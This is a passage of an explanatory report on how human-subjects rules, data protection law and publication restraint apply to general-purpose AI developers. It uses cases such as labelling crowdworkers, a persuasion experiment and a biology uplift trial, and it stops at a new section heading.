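# Applying research ethics to general-purpose AI: human subjects, personal data and responsible publication

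## The ethics rules for research and whom they bind

Research ethics is the set of principles and procedures for how researchers treat the people they study, the information they keep about those people and the knowledge they produce. Most of it grew out of medicine. Companies that build general-purpose AI systems now do much of what it covers. They run experiments on volunteers and customers, copy personal information in bulk, and sometimes discover things that would help someone do serious harm. The existing rules often apply to these companies only in part or not at all.

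General-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to produce prose, computer code or commands to other software. Companies that train the most capable of these systems are usually called frontier developers.

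Companies that develop general-purpose AI affect people well before anyone uses the product. They start by collecting data from web pages, books, images, licensed archives and, at some companies, earlier users' conversations. Most people who wrote this material or appear in it never learn of its new use. Paid workers then label data, which can involve writing sample answers, ranking the system's attempts, or reading violent and sexual text to help train a filter to catch it. Companies also recruit participants for tests such as uplift trials, which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task, often a potentially dangerous one. They then release the system to the public, either as a service they control or as open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download. Research continues during use, since a company can give half its users an altered version and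 compare how the two groups behave.

Rules for research on people cover some research on general-purpose AI, data protection law covers some, and scientists' looser customs for holding back dangerous results cover the rest. These three have separate histories and bind different parties.

### Research on people

The first well-known modern code of research ethics, the Nuremberg Code of 1947, came out of the criminal trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It gave the judges a standard for the doctors' conduct and put the subject's voluntary consent first. In 1964 the World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of recommendations for doctors who do research, which it has revised many times since. Neither document is a statute, so each has legal force only where a legislature,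 regulator or funder writes it into its own rules.

The American rules owe more to a scandal at home. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked untreated syphilis in several hundred poor black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. That study and other abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which created a national commission to identify the principles that should underlie research on people. The commission met for four days in February 1976 at the Belmont Conference Center, then monthly. The government published its Belmont Report on April 18, 1979. The report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*, centers on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

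Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who can't fully do so. In practice it requires informed consent, which the Commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Commission thought that a research volunteer might want to know considerably more than a patient would, because the volunteer takes on risks without needing the procedure. Investigators may withhold some information if full disclosure would spoil the study, but not if it would merely inconvenience them. The concealment must be truly necessary, hide no risks beyond minimal ones (roughly, those of daily life or a routine examination) and come with a plan to debrief people where appropriate.

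Beneficence is an obligation to do no harm and to get the most benefit for the least harm. A committee applying it has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and determine whether the study needs human subjects at all. Benefits to society count, but effects on the subjects normally carry special weight, so a large public benefit does not automatically justify a risk to them.

Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. In the Tuskegee study, one of the Commission's examples, investigators used disadvantaged rural black men to study a disease that also affected other people. Researchers should not pick subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. Nearly the same question of justice arises when a developer hires workers in a poor country to read disturbing text for a product it sells mostly in rich countries.

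The Commission also distinguished practice, which aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client, from research, which aims at knowledge that generalises. It wanted a review of any activity that contains an element of research. The Commission had clinics in mind, but a software company that alters its chatbot to see what happens may also be improving a service and learning about people in general at the same time. On the Commission's approach, the learning would be enough to call for review, though the law covers fewer activities.

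### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Belmont Report is not legally binding by itself. The binding rules are federal regulations, which the government first published in 1974 and revised in the early 1980s based on the report. According to *45 CFR 46*, HHS's guide to the regulations, HHS and 14 other departments and agencies adopted a uniform text in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule. The agencies revised it in 2017 and generally required compliance from January 2019. The system works primarily through institutional review boards (IRBs), the American form of the ethics committee, which must approve research on people before it starts (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*).

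*Protection of Human Subjects*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), applies to research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. This includes a university study funded by a federal grant, and a company's study if a participating agency pays for it.

For decades, institutions could also choose to apply the rule to research without federal funding. An institution that takes federal research money signs a written assurance that it will follow the rule, and the form had a box for extending that promise to all its research. Between 74% and 90% of institutions historically ticked it, according to figures the bioethicist Michelle Meyer cites in *There Oughta Be a Law* (2021). This may be why people who trained at universities tend to assume that the rule covers everyone.

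In June 2025, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the rule for research that HHS conducts or supports, announced that it planned to remove the box. By January 2026 the office had not followed up, having lost staff, including its director, to layoffs and a hiring freeze, according to the Health Care Compliance Association's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026). Universities can still review privately funded studies under their own policies, and nearly all do, but removing the box would end the federal promise that the office could enforce. The office did little enforcement even before the cuts. Meyer counts 15 compliance evaluations closed in 2016, one in 2017, one in 2018 and two in the part of 2019 that she could cover.

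In its advice to research participants, HHS gives research that private companies fund and carry out on their own premises as the standard example of research outside the Common Rule, the federal rule on human-subjects research. The exception is that a drug company studying a drug it plans to sell in the United States must follow very similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if it receives no federal grant. Congress can therefore bind private research, and in medicine it had a convenient way to do so because companies need the FDA's approval to sell their drugs. A frontier AI developer needs no comparable federal approval to release a chatbot.

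The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which revised the rule, acknowledges that the agencies have no statutory authority to apply it directly to all research on people in the United States. In 2015 the agencies had proposed a modest extension to clinical trials without federal money at institutions that already received federal support for other research. About 70 comments discussed the idea, and a slim majority opposed it. The agencies dropped it as too complicated and likely to cover low-risk work. Some commenters made what seems a more important point, that the real gap was facilities with no federal funding at all and only Congress could close it. A developer that pays for its own studies falls into this gap, and the proposal would not have covered it.

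The Common Rule normally doesn't cover a frontier developer unless it takes federal money for a study on people. FDA rules may apply if the study tests a medical product, and some states, such as Virginia, regulate human-subjects research that the federal rules don't cover. When a company works with a university, the university's committee may have authority over the part its own staff perform. Otherwise, review is voluntary, and a company that chooses it can later stop. Meyer notes that the genetics company 23andMe has sent much of its research to an independent board, and that Microsoft has done so with some of its projects.

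### Data protection

Data protection law regulates records about people rather than experiments on them. Its central principle is purpose limitation, which requires whoever collects personal information to specify what it is for and bars them from later using it in incompatible ways. A US advisory committee proposed an early version in 1973, under which people could stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The department it advised issued the first human-subjects regulations a year later. The United States never enacted a general federal statute based on this principle, but the European Union has written it into law, most recently in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018.

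EU data protection law applies no matter who funds the research. It binds companies directly, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU, and regulators can fine them up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover. It protects personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, even when that information is public. A blog post that names its author is therefore still personal data after a developer copies it from the open web.

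Data protection is therefore the only one of the three bodies of rules that firmly binds a frontier developer, but it covers only how personal data is handled. Consent is just one of several legal grounds for using data, so a company can lawfully use information about people who never agreed. A study can also hurt its participants while handling their records properly.

### Restraint in publishing dangerous results

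Scientists have also agreed at times to hold back work because others might misuse it or because something might escape from the laboratory. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, under containment matched to the risk of each experiment. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines, which bound the laboratories it funded. Private companies followed them voluntarily.

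Asilomar dealt with doing experiments, while the sharpest argument over publishing them came in 2011, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board, which could only make recommendations, asked the journals to leave out the methods but changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012. Secrecy law and export controls prohibit disclosing some narrow classes of information. For ordinary dual-use findings, which can serve both protection and serious harm, restraint depends on the conscience of authors and editors or on grant conditions. A frontier developer that pays for its own research and publishes it on its own website is subject to neither grant conditions nor an editor's decision.

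### A proposal to extend Belmont to training data

In February 2024 Kristen Greene and four co-authors at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, proposed in the magazine *Computer* that AI research should adopt the Belmont principles. NIST presented the paper as the authors' own work, not as official guidance. The team argued that training databases can hold information scraped from the web whose sources may never have consented to its use, which they regarded as a violation of respect for persons. They wanted developers to obtain informed consent, design studies to minimise risk and select subjects fairly.

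On justice, the Commission was mainly concerned with people whom researchers wrongly included, such as the men at Tuskegee. In the proposal's account, the danger with training data is often wrongful exclusion, since a face recognition system trained mostly on one demographic group is worse at telling apart members of other groups. This seems right, and it is the part of the proposal that carries over most easily.

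Consent is harder to get, though researchers can get it when they build a dataset from people they deal with directly. The anthropologist Mary Gray (2024) describes in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* how the makers of ASL Citizen collected about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language with the signers' informed consent and let them withdraw their data at any time. A developer that copies a large share of the public web can't identify most of the people who wrote it, let alone ask them. Using only the data of those who agreed would also skew the dataset toward people who answer such requests, so respect for persons would conflict with justice.

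The proposal creates no duty either. "We're not advocating more government regulation. We're advocating thoughtfulness," Greene said, and she described ethical review in the private sector as a choice. The principles therefore lack the enforcement they have in a hospital, where a committee can refuse to let a study begin. The same year, HHS held a workshop session on applying Belmont and the Common Rule to AI research. Its listed speakers came from universities and a hospital system, institutions already used to the rules.

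### Where the rules come under strain

Even if Congress extended the Common Rule to every company, some difficulties would remain, because general-purpose AI doesn't fit assumptions that all three bodies of rules share.

Research ethics rules assume that somebody can say what an activity is for. A consent form describes a procedure and its foreseeable risks. Purpose limitation requires a purpose definite enough that a later use could be incompatible with it, and "training a general-purpose model" barely meets that requirement. An editor weighing a dual-use paper considers a particular result. But an AI developer releases one system that will draft letters, tutor children, advise on medication and write software, and part of the reason for building it is that nobody has to list the uses in advance.

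The number of users is a further problem. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, the expected number of cases in a study with 500 participants is 0.005. The investigators would almost certainly see none, and a committee could reasonably call the risk negligible. Across 800 million users, the same rate means 8,000 people harmed. Other effects, such as a slow shift in how people argue or whom they trust, don't show up in any single user. Gray describes a common criticism that the Belmont principles are too individualistic to deal with social life. In a footnote, the Commission declined to set any policy on "social experimentation" and left that to a successor body.

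Much of the protection in these rules depends on people being able to stop a study or the use of their data. A participant can leave a study, a committee can suspend one, and a person can ask a company to erase a record. But erasing the record does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and no regulator can recall open weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Researchers who practice publication restraint have the most experience with this problem, since a printed method could never be recalled either, but their tradition has the least legal backing of the three.

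## Deciding whether AI work counts as research on people, and who reviews it

A company that pays people to rank a chatbot's answers, or alters the chatbot for half of its users, should decide early whether those people are research subjects. If they are, an ethics committee normally has to approve the study before it starts. American researchers generally use the definitions in the Common Rule to decide. A developer that the rule doesn't bind also has reasons to use them. Its university partners have to, some AI conferences ask authors about ethics committee approval, and applying the definitions makes a team spell out what it wants to learn and about whom.

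### Three questions to answer in order

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the definitions and exemptions. A team should apply them by answering three questions before it collects anything.

1. Is the activity research? It is if someone designed it as a systematic investigation to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can qualify.
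2. Does an investigator obtain information about a living person? One way is to interact with the person, or change something in their surroundings, and then use or analyse the resulting information. Another is to use or generate private information about someone whose identity the investigator can readily work out.
3. Does an exemption apply? If not, a board has to approve the study.

A "no" to either of the first two takes the activity outside the rule altogether.

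Whether something is research depends on whether its purpose is to produce general knowledge. A plan to publish is good evidence of that purpose, but the definition doesn't mention publication. The same comparison of two chatbot versions is research if the team wants to know whether flattery makes people trust chatbots, but not if it only wants to choose a version. Research inside a service programme still counts as research, though companies are tempted to call everything product development. The rule explicitly excludes some activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and authorised national security operations.

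Three exemptions matter for most AI work:

- Surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behaviour are exempt if the investigator records the answers without identities, or if disclosure couldn't reasonably damage someone's legal position, finances, job, education or reputation.
- "Benign behavioral interventions" are exempt on the same conditions if adults agree to them in advance. They must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the regulation's examples. Deception rules out the exemption unless people agreed beforehand to being misled.
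- Reuse of existing records is exempt if they are publicly available, or if the investigator records the information without identities, contacts nobody and doesn't try to re-identify anyone.

A survey or benign intervention that records sensitive answers with identities attached can still be exempt, but a board must first check the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality. Neither exemption covers surveys of children or benign interventions with them. So a covered study that asks 15-year-olds about their chatbot use needs a board's approval, even if the questions are mild.

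The regulation is less clear about who decides that a study is exempt. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, write that only a board can certify an exemption. But the regulation expressly gives boards authority over exempt studies only where the exemption depends on the limited privacy check. For other exempt studies, HHS's enforcement office recommends that investigators not decide this for their own work. This is good advice for companies too, since the person who wants a study to go ahead is badly placed to judge whether it's harmless, and a colleague from another team can answer three questions in an afternoon.

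### Four cases, from easy to hard

Scraping public web pages is the easiest case. Under the Common Rule, a training set of billions of pages usually involves no human subjects, because the developer doesn't interact with the people who wrote the pages and information anyone can read isn't private. If private information has ended up in public anyway, its reuse is exempt. EU data protection law still applies. But the Common Rule also counts people as human subjects when an investigator *generates* identifiable private information about them, so a study that used a model to infer from named people's public posts which of them are ill could well need review.

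Analysis of chat logs is harder to classify. The logs are private because people type things into a chatbot for a particular purpose and can reasonably expect the company not to publish them. Logs without account names can still identify people, since users mention their employers, children and diagnoses. If someone else removes all identifying details before the analysts see the records, the analysis has no human subjects.

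Removing names is often not enough to stop people from counting as research subjects. Borges built an AI agent with a name and a phone number and added it to group chats with his friends. A small study by Borges and Gill (2026), *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, analysed about 16,000 WhatsApp messages, mostly from those groups. Some of the messages date from before the agent joined, when his friends were only talking to one another. Borges and Gill chose the chats partly by whether members consented, and replaced names with single letters. This hides the friends' identities from readers, but Borges was in the chats and knows who wrote what, so the friends would be subjects under the Common Rule's definition.

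Whether a product experiment needs ethics review depends almost entirely on whether it counts as research. A developer that gives a random half of its users an altered chatbot has manipulated their surroundings, and it analyses information about their responses. If the experiment aims to produce general knowledge, the users are subjects. The exemption for benign interventions won't apply, because it requires people to agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection, and users typically don't know that they are in an experiment. A review board would then have to decide whether the experiment could go ahead without consent.

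A paid red-teamer, whom a developer hires to make a model misbehave, usually isn't a subject, because the developer is studying the model. But the red-teamer can become a subject without doing anything differently, if the developer also studies which kinds of people break its model or how the work affects them. In one project that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers also drew up a taxonomy of offensive language and used it to classify what the workers wrote. Someone could infer from the resulting dataset which workers were prone to abusive language or good at producing it. The exemption for benign interventions may not apply to research on red-teamers, since much of the material is likely to be offensive. A participant in an uplift trial may type much the same things into the same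 system, but is a subject from the start because the trial measures the participant's performance.

### Whether a labeller is a subject

Kaushik and colleagues argue that ranking two chatbot answers doesn't by itself make a labeller a human subject, even though the labeller has interacted with an investigator and the developer uses the result. The definition requires information *about* the person, and a label is usually information *from* the person about something else.

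In some crowdwork, researchers are clearly studying the workers themselves. One experiment paid two groups of workers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage, offered one group another $0.15 for each question that fooled a model, and compared the two groups' questions. In another, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender. These workers were subjects because the researchers used them as a sample to learn how people behave.

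Kaushik and colleagues argue that ordinary labelling should be classified the same way whether researchers or crowdworkers do it, because the task is the same. Researchers often label small datasets themselves and hire crowdworkers for larger ones. For instance, one team paid crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did its own highlighting. Either the researcher and the crowdworker are both subjects or neither is, and nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. If supplying information that a study uses were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd. Kaushik and colleagues therefore conclude that labellers are part of the research team.

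This seems the right reading of the definition, but it fits some labelling tasks better than others. A word in a sentence has a correct part of speech, whoever labels it, but there is often no correct answer to which of two chatbot replies is better. If a developer collects rankings to learn what people prefer, the labellers start to look like a sample of the public, and their rankings like information about them.

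University boards would probably disagree about whether a study of rankings counts as research on people. Under a policy at Whittier College, interviews that focus on things, products or policies "may not meet the definition of human subjects research". Loyola University's policy covers any project that gathers data by interacting with people and then presents or publishes it. A published study of rankings could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

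In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, leans towards treating crowdworkers as participants, noting that this would bring oversight and protection to people who may be reading disturbing material for a living. Kaushik and colleagues would rather leave their protection to employment law and workplace safety rules. However, platforms commonly engage crowdworkers as independent contractors, whom much of employment law doesn't cover. Even if a developer decides that its labellers aren't research subjects, it can have someone other than the project's manager check their working terms.

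### Avoiding review by splitting a study

The distinction between *about* and *from* also opens a loophole. Several teams have paid crowdworkers to write questions or sentences, trained models on the text and released the datasets with anonymous worker codes. They may not have needed review, because they analysed only the text that came from the workers. Another team later used those datasets to study the workers themselves. It found that models trained on one group's writing did poorly on another group's, and it trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. It may not have needed review either, because it never interacted with the workers and had only anonymous data. A single team that both collected the text and studied the workers would have needed review.

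Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that anyone who gathers data from people and plans to publish a dataset that others could use to study those people would need approval first. The amendment wouldn't stop a team from splitting its own work into two protocols, one to collect the data and one to analyse the anonymised records later. To prevent that, they suggest that boards look at a whole portfolio of related studies together.

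The second manoeuvre is the main concern for a frontier developer, which rarely publishes its ranking data but keeps it and can use it to study new questions for years. This can happen without anyone intending to evade review. A team might collect rankings to train a model, and two years later someone notices that the same records would show how political views affect what people call a helpful answer. Portfolio review works only if researchers can say in advance what they might ask, and in machine learning they often can't. A workable substitute is to go through the three questions again each time someone proposes a new use of old data.

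### What AI papers report

McKee had a language model read 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, and pick out those that collected new data from people. The model then recorded whether these papers reported independent ethical review, consent and payment.

| Conference | Papers | With new human data | Report review | Report consent | Report payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
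| NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | 5,005 | 304 | 163 (54%) | 133 (44%) | 102 (34%) |
| AAAI, 2021–2023 | 4,551 | 534 | 53 (10%) | 14 (3%) | 104 (19%) |
| Both | 9,556 | 838 | 216 (26%) | 147 (18%) | 206 (25%) |

These figures don't mean that three quarters of the papers broke a rule. McKee prompted the model to count annotators as participants, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that most annotators aren't subjects. Authors may also have obtained approval without mentioning it. The model also made mistakes, and McKee removed only some of them after spot checks. Still, 14 of 534 papers is a very low count for consent. Kaushik and colleagues report an even lower share from an older survey of language processing, a neighbouring field. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at its main conferences between 2015 and 2020, 14 described board review or an exemption.

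According to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 that asks authors about risks to participants, board approvals and hourly pay. NeurIPS authors reported review more than five times as often as AAAI authors. The two conferences attract somewhat different work, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference, but asking authors about review takes little effort and probably helps.

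People outside large institutions have more difficulty getting their research reviewed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed how 113 people in the United States supervised a simulated AI agent through a day of emails, purchases and travel. Yan had no institutional sponsor or access to an ethics board, and reports that nobody reviewed the study or determined that it was exempt. Participants consented, earned $10 for about 11 minutes and used no real accounts. A board would very likely have exempted the study as a benign intervention.

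It is more troubling when researchers declare their own study exempt, as a French team did with a persuasion experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 American adults to read texts on ten divisive political issues. The team had trained a model on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments, and this model wrote some of the texts, tailoring them to each reader's age, politics and personal values. On average, the model's texts shifted readers' views about three times as far as a neutral text did. The team obtained consent and debriefed everyone afterwards. The researchers explained that no board had reviewed the study because the work involved only questionnaires "without any intervention on human participants".

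The Common Rule probably didn't apply to a team at French institutions. But under its definitions, giving people texts written to change their minds and measuring whether they do is clearly an intervention. The study might have qualified for the exemption for benign interventions, since it was short and the adults in it had agreed to take part. But that exemption requires that the intervention have no significant lasting effect, and the team measured attitudes only immediately after the reading. Somebody outside the team should have decided whether the study was exempt.

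*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reports the worry that exporting US review boards to countries with other values and practices amounts to "ethical imperialism". This is a fair objection to requiring a particular kind of board, but it is less persuasive against independent review in general.

### Comparing the possible reviewers

A board that meets the Common Rule's standards has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest take no part in the decision. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's managers can't overrule a refusal. Even a board like this is weak on independence, because four members of a five-member board can be the institution's employees.

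A developer outside the rule can choose among roughly four kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Independence | Knowledge of AI | Power to stop a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own committee | Low | High | As much as management grants |
| A commercial board | Moderate, since the developer pays | Often limited | Weak if the developer can go elsewhere |
| A university partner's board | Fairly high | Varies | Strong over university staff, none over the company's |
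| A government institute's board | High towards developers, low towards the government | High | Strong, but only over the institute's studies |

Google DeepMind has one of the better-described company committees. Paterson and Hawkins (2022) explain in *Best practices for data enrichment*, a post on the company's website, that its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC), which dates from 2019 or earlier, follows the model of hospital and university boards. HuBREC oversees experiments that study people, for example how they make decisions with an AI system. Paid labelling and model evaluation go through a separate process, with its own guidelines on pay, pilot runs and communication. The company draws much the same line as Kaushik and colleagues, but it sensibly gives labelling some review too. The post doesn't name the committee's members or report any refusals, so outsiders can't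 tell how often the committee has blocked a project.

Other companies have bodies of this kind. McKee mentions an Ethics Review Program at Microsoft Research, and Facebook, now Meta, announced an internal review process for research in 2014 after a public row over an experiment on its users' news feeds. All of these bodies have a structural conflict of interest, because their members, or the people who appointed them, work for a company that wants the results. McKee adds that developers sometimes ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements before they try an unreleased model. Even when an agreement allows people to report harm, its legal language may frighten them out of doing so. An internal committee ought to catch this, but it would have to question its own company's lawyers.

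Commercial boards review studies for a fee and do much of their work on drug trials. Their members don't work for the developer, which is an advantage over an internal committee. But an AI developer that dislikes a board's decision can try another board or go ahead without one. A developer can reduce this problem by publicly committing, before it submits a study, to abide by one board's decision.

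A university board is usually more independent, and its decisions have legal force if the university works under the Common Rule. OpenAI took this route for part of its research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT, a trial with nearly 1,000 participants that it and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025 and described as board-approved. The limits of this arrangement were already clear from the Facebook case. Cornell University's board treated Facebook's data collection separately from the Cornell researchers' analysis. It decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for its own purposes, even though Cornell researchers helped to design and write up the study.

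A government body that tests frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, has expertise that few universities can match and doesn't depend on a developer's sales. If it used its own review board, however, the same government would employ the researchers and oversee the reviewers. An American equivalent could also easily avoid review under the Common Rule, which doesn't count authorised operations in support of national security as research and lets each agency determine which of its activities qualify.

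All four kinds of reviewer can also be poorly equipped for the range of problems that AI research raises. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reaches this conclusion about most academic and corporate committees in *Looking before we leap?*, which draws on a literature review and on workshops and interviews with committee members and researchers. It gives as one reason that these committees traditionally review only research with human subjects. Interviews can't establish how often committees miss something important, but the regulation supports the institute's conclusion. Under the regulation, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. In the persuasion experiment, a board would have considered the 835 readers but not the voters whom someone might later target with the same method. Some universities have created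 separate boards to review effects on society.

An outside board advised by the company's experts is probably the best available way to review studies that carry more than minimal risk. The Common Rule already lets a board invite specialists to advise it, as long as they don't vote. The developer's engineers could explain what the model is likely to do, and the board would decide whether to expose people to it.

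Public reporting of decisions is still the hardest thing to get from any reviewer. The Common Rule requires a board to give the investigator and the institution written reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't require the board to tell the public. McKee's guidelines instead make authors responsible for reporting which body reviewed the study, what it decided and the reference number. A developer could also report on studies it never publishes by releasing yearly counts of how many it submitted for review, changed and abandoned.

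## Running studies with recruited participants and paid data workers

The traditional rules fit best when a developer recruits people for a study, because the developer knows who they are and can talk to them before, during and after the study. Hospitals and psychology departments have run such studies for decades, and most of their procedures carry over to AI. But those procedures are designed to protect participants, so they do little for outsiders whom a study might endanger. They also don't automatically cover the paid workers who label and rank a developer's data.

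### Writing the protocol

The protocol is the plan that a review board approves before anyone signs up. It should begin with recruitment, since some people find it hard to refuse to take part. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, recruited its own employees for a pilot study with OpenAI on whether AI helps novices with biology experiments. The laboratory's human-subjects board approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. Recruiting staff makes some sense when the skills are sensitive, because an employer already knows a good deal about its staff. But employees may wonder whether their boss will notice if they refuse, so someone outside their line of management should ask them.

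The medical challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, is a useful model for the consent text. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies its standards to online research that exposes people to something harmful, such as conspiracy theories. Researchers should explain the purpose, procedures, risks and benefits in plain language, leave time for questions and name a contact for later ones. In an AI study, participants should also know who will read their conversations with the system, whether the company may train on those conversations, and whether the model may change during the study.

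Doctors running challenge trials first check that no safer method would answer the question, then use the lowest dose that works. An AI developer can similarly try a test on a computer before putting anyone in a laboratory.

Payment should match people's time, effort and inconvenience but not be so high that they disregard the risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, warns that bonuses can tempt participants to break the study's conditions. For example, someone in the group without AI could use a commercial chatbot at home. A bonus for finishing also means that participants lose money if they quit. Developers can mostly avoid this by paying the bonus in proportion to the sessions attended.

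Participants should be able to leave at any time and keep what they have earned. The protocol should also include rules for stopping the whole study, for instance if several participants report distress. Afterwards, the team debriefs participants by telling them whatever it held back and dealing with any harm. The team should also set a date for deleting the key that links names to records, and include it in the consent form. If there are follow-up surveys, the date has to be later because the team still needs to know whom to contact.

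### An uplift trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills relevant to building a virus from its genetic sequence. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Staff gave safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no help with the tasks. The scorers didn't know which group each participant was in.

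Advarra, a commercial review board, approved the protocol and every amendment. The team also had a biosafety committee, and it needed permission to publish from an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Two of the advisory board's ten members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The industry therefore had a small say in whether results about its own products were published.

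Participants gave written consent. The recruitment and consent materials told them they could withdraw without penalty and still be paid for their time. They were paid hourly, with a bonus for completing the protocol. The bonus probably helped attendance, since 128 people came to at least 35 sessions, though it may also have kept some who would rather have left. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, the kind of cheating that *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The team gave participants aliases such as "Wise Wolf", while software logged which applications they used and for how long.

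AI made no significant difference on the main measure, which was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a large benefit.

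The trial turned out to be too small. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This matters ethically because a board approves risks in exchange for knowledge, and an inconclusive study produces less of it. A larger pilot would probably have shown how hard the tasks were.

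Such results also go out of date quickly. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, one of the trial's researchers reports that it cost $1.9 million, that a team of four worked on it for more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI helped novices substantially with biology problems on a computer. The weak result in the laboratory may therefore reflect the difficulty of manual work or the limits of mid-2025 models, and doesn't show that novices in general gain little from AI.

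### When the main risk falls on outsiders

The trial posed little danger to its participants. The more serious risk was that one of them might later misuse what they had learned in it. Even a perfect consent form wouldn't address that risk, because participants can't accept it on behalf of strangers. A review board may not address it either, since the Common Rule tells boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from a study.

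Challenge trials have a similar problem, because a volunteer can infect other people. Sen and colleagues list two precautions: monitoring to stop the infection from spreading, and telling volunteers about the risk to others. Neither works as well for an uplift trial. Doctors can quarantine an infected volunteer until the infection clears, but participants in an uplift trial keep the skills they learn. And a consent form that explained exactly why a set of tasks was worrying would also reveal how they fit together. The form can reasonably tell participants that some people could misuse these skills and ask them not to pass on what they learn, but it shouldn't go into much more detail.

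Most of the protection therefore has to come from the study's design. Hong and colleagues used non-pathogenic materials and chose five tasks that didn't connect biologically, so completing them all wouldn't produce anything dangerous. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The team acknowledges that these choices made the trial less realistic, but the added safety seems well worth the loss of realism.

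Screening participants during recruitment is another safeguard. The trial's entry requirements included age, English and inexperience, and the paper doesn't mention background checks. Recruiting without them seems defensible when a study tests basic skills that universities teach to undergraduates. It would be harder to defend in the studies that METR's author wants next, on whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapons designs. He expects those studies to need more oversight.

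An uplift trial should also stop early if the AI helps too much. Drug trials often have a rule that a committee ends the trial once the drug clearly works, so that everyone can have it. An uplift trial should end at that point because each further session trains more people in a sensitive skill. The published paper describes no such rule, and success rates were so low that one would hardly have applied. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to the AI group in August, weeks after the trial began, and either could have been much more capable than the models the team had planned for. A protocol can require someone to test each new model before participants get it.

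### Hiding who is speaking

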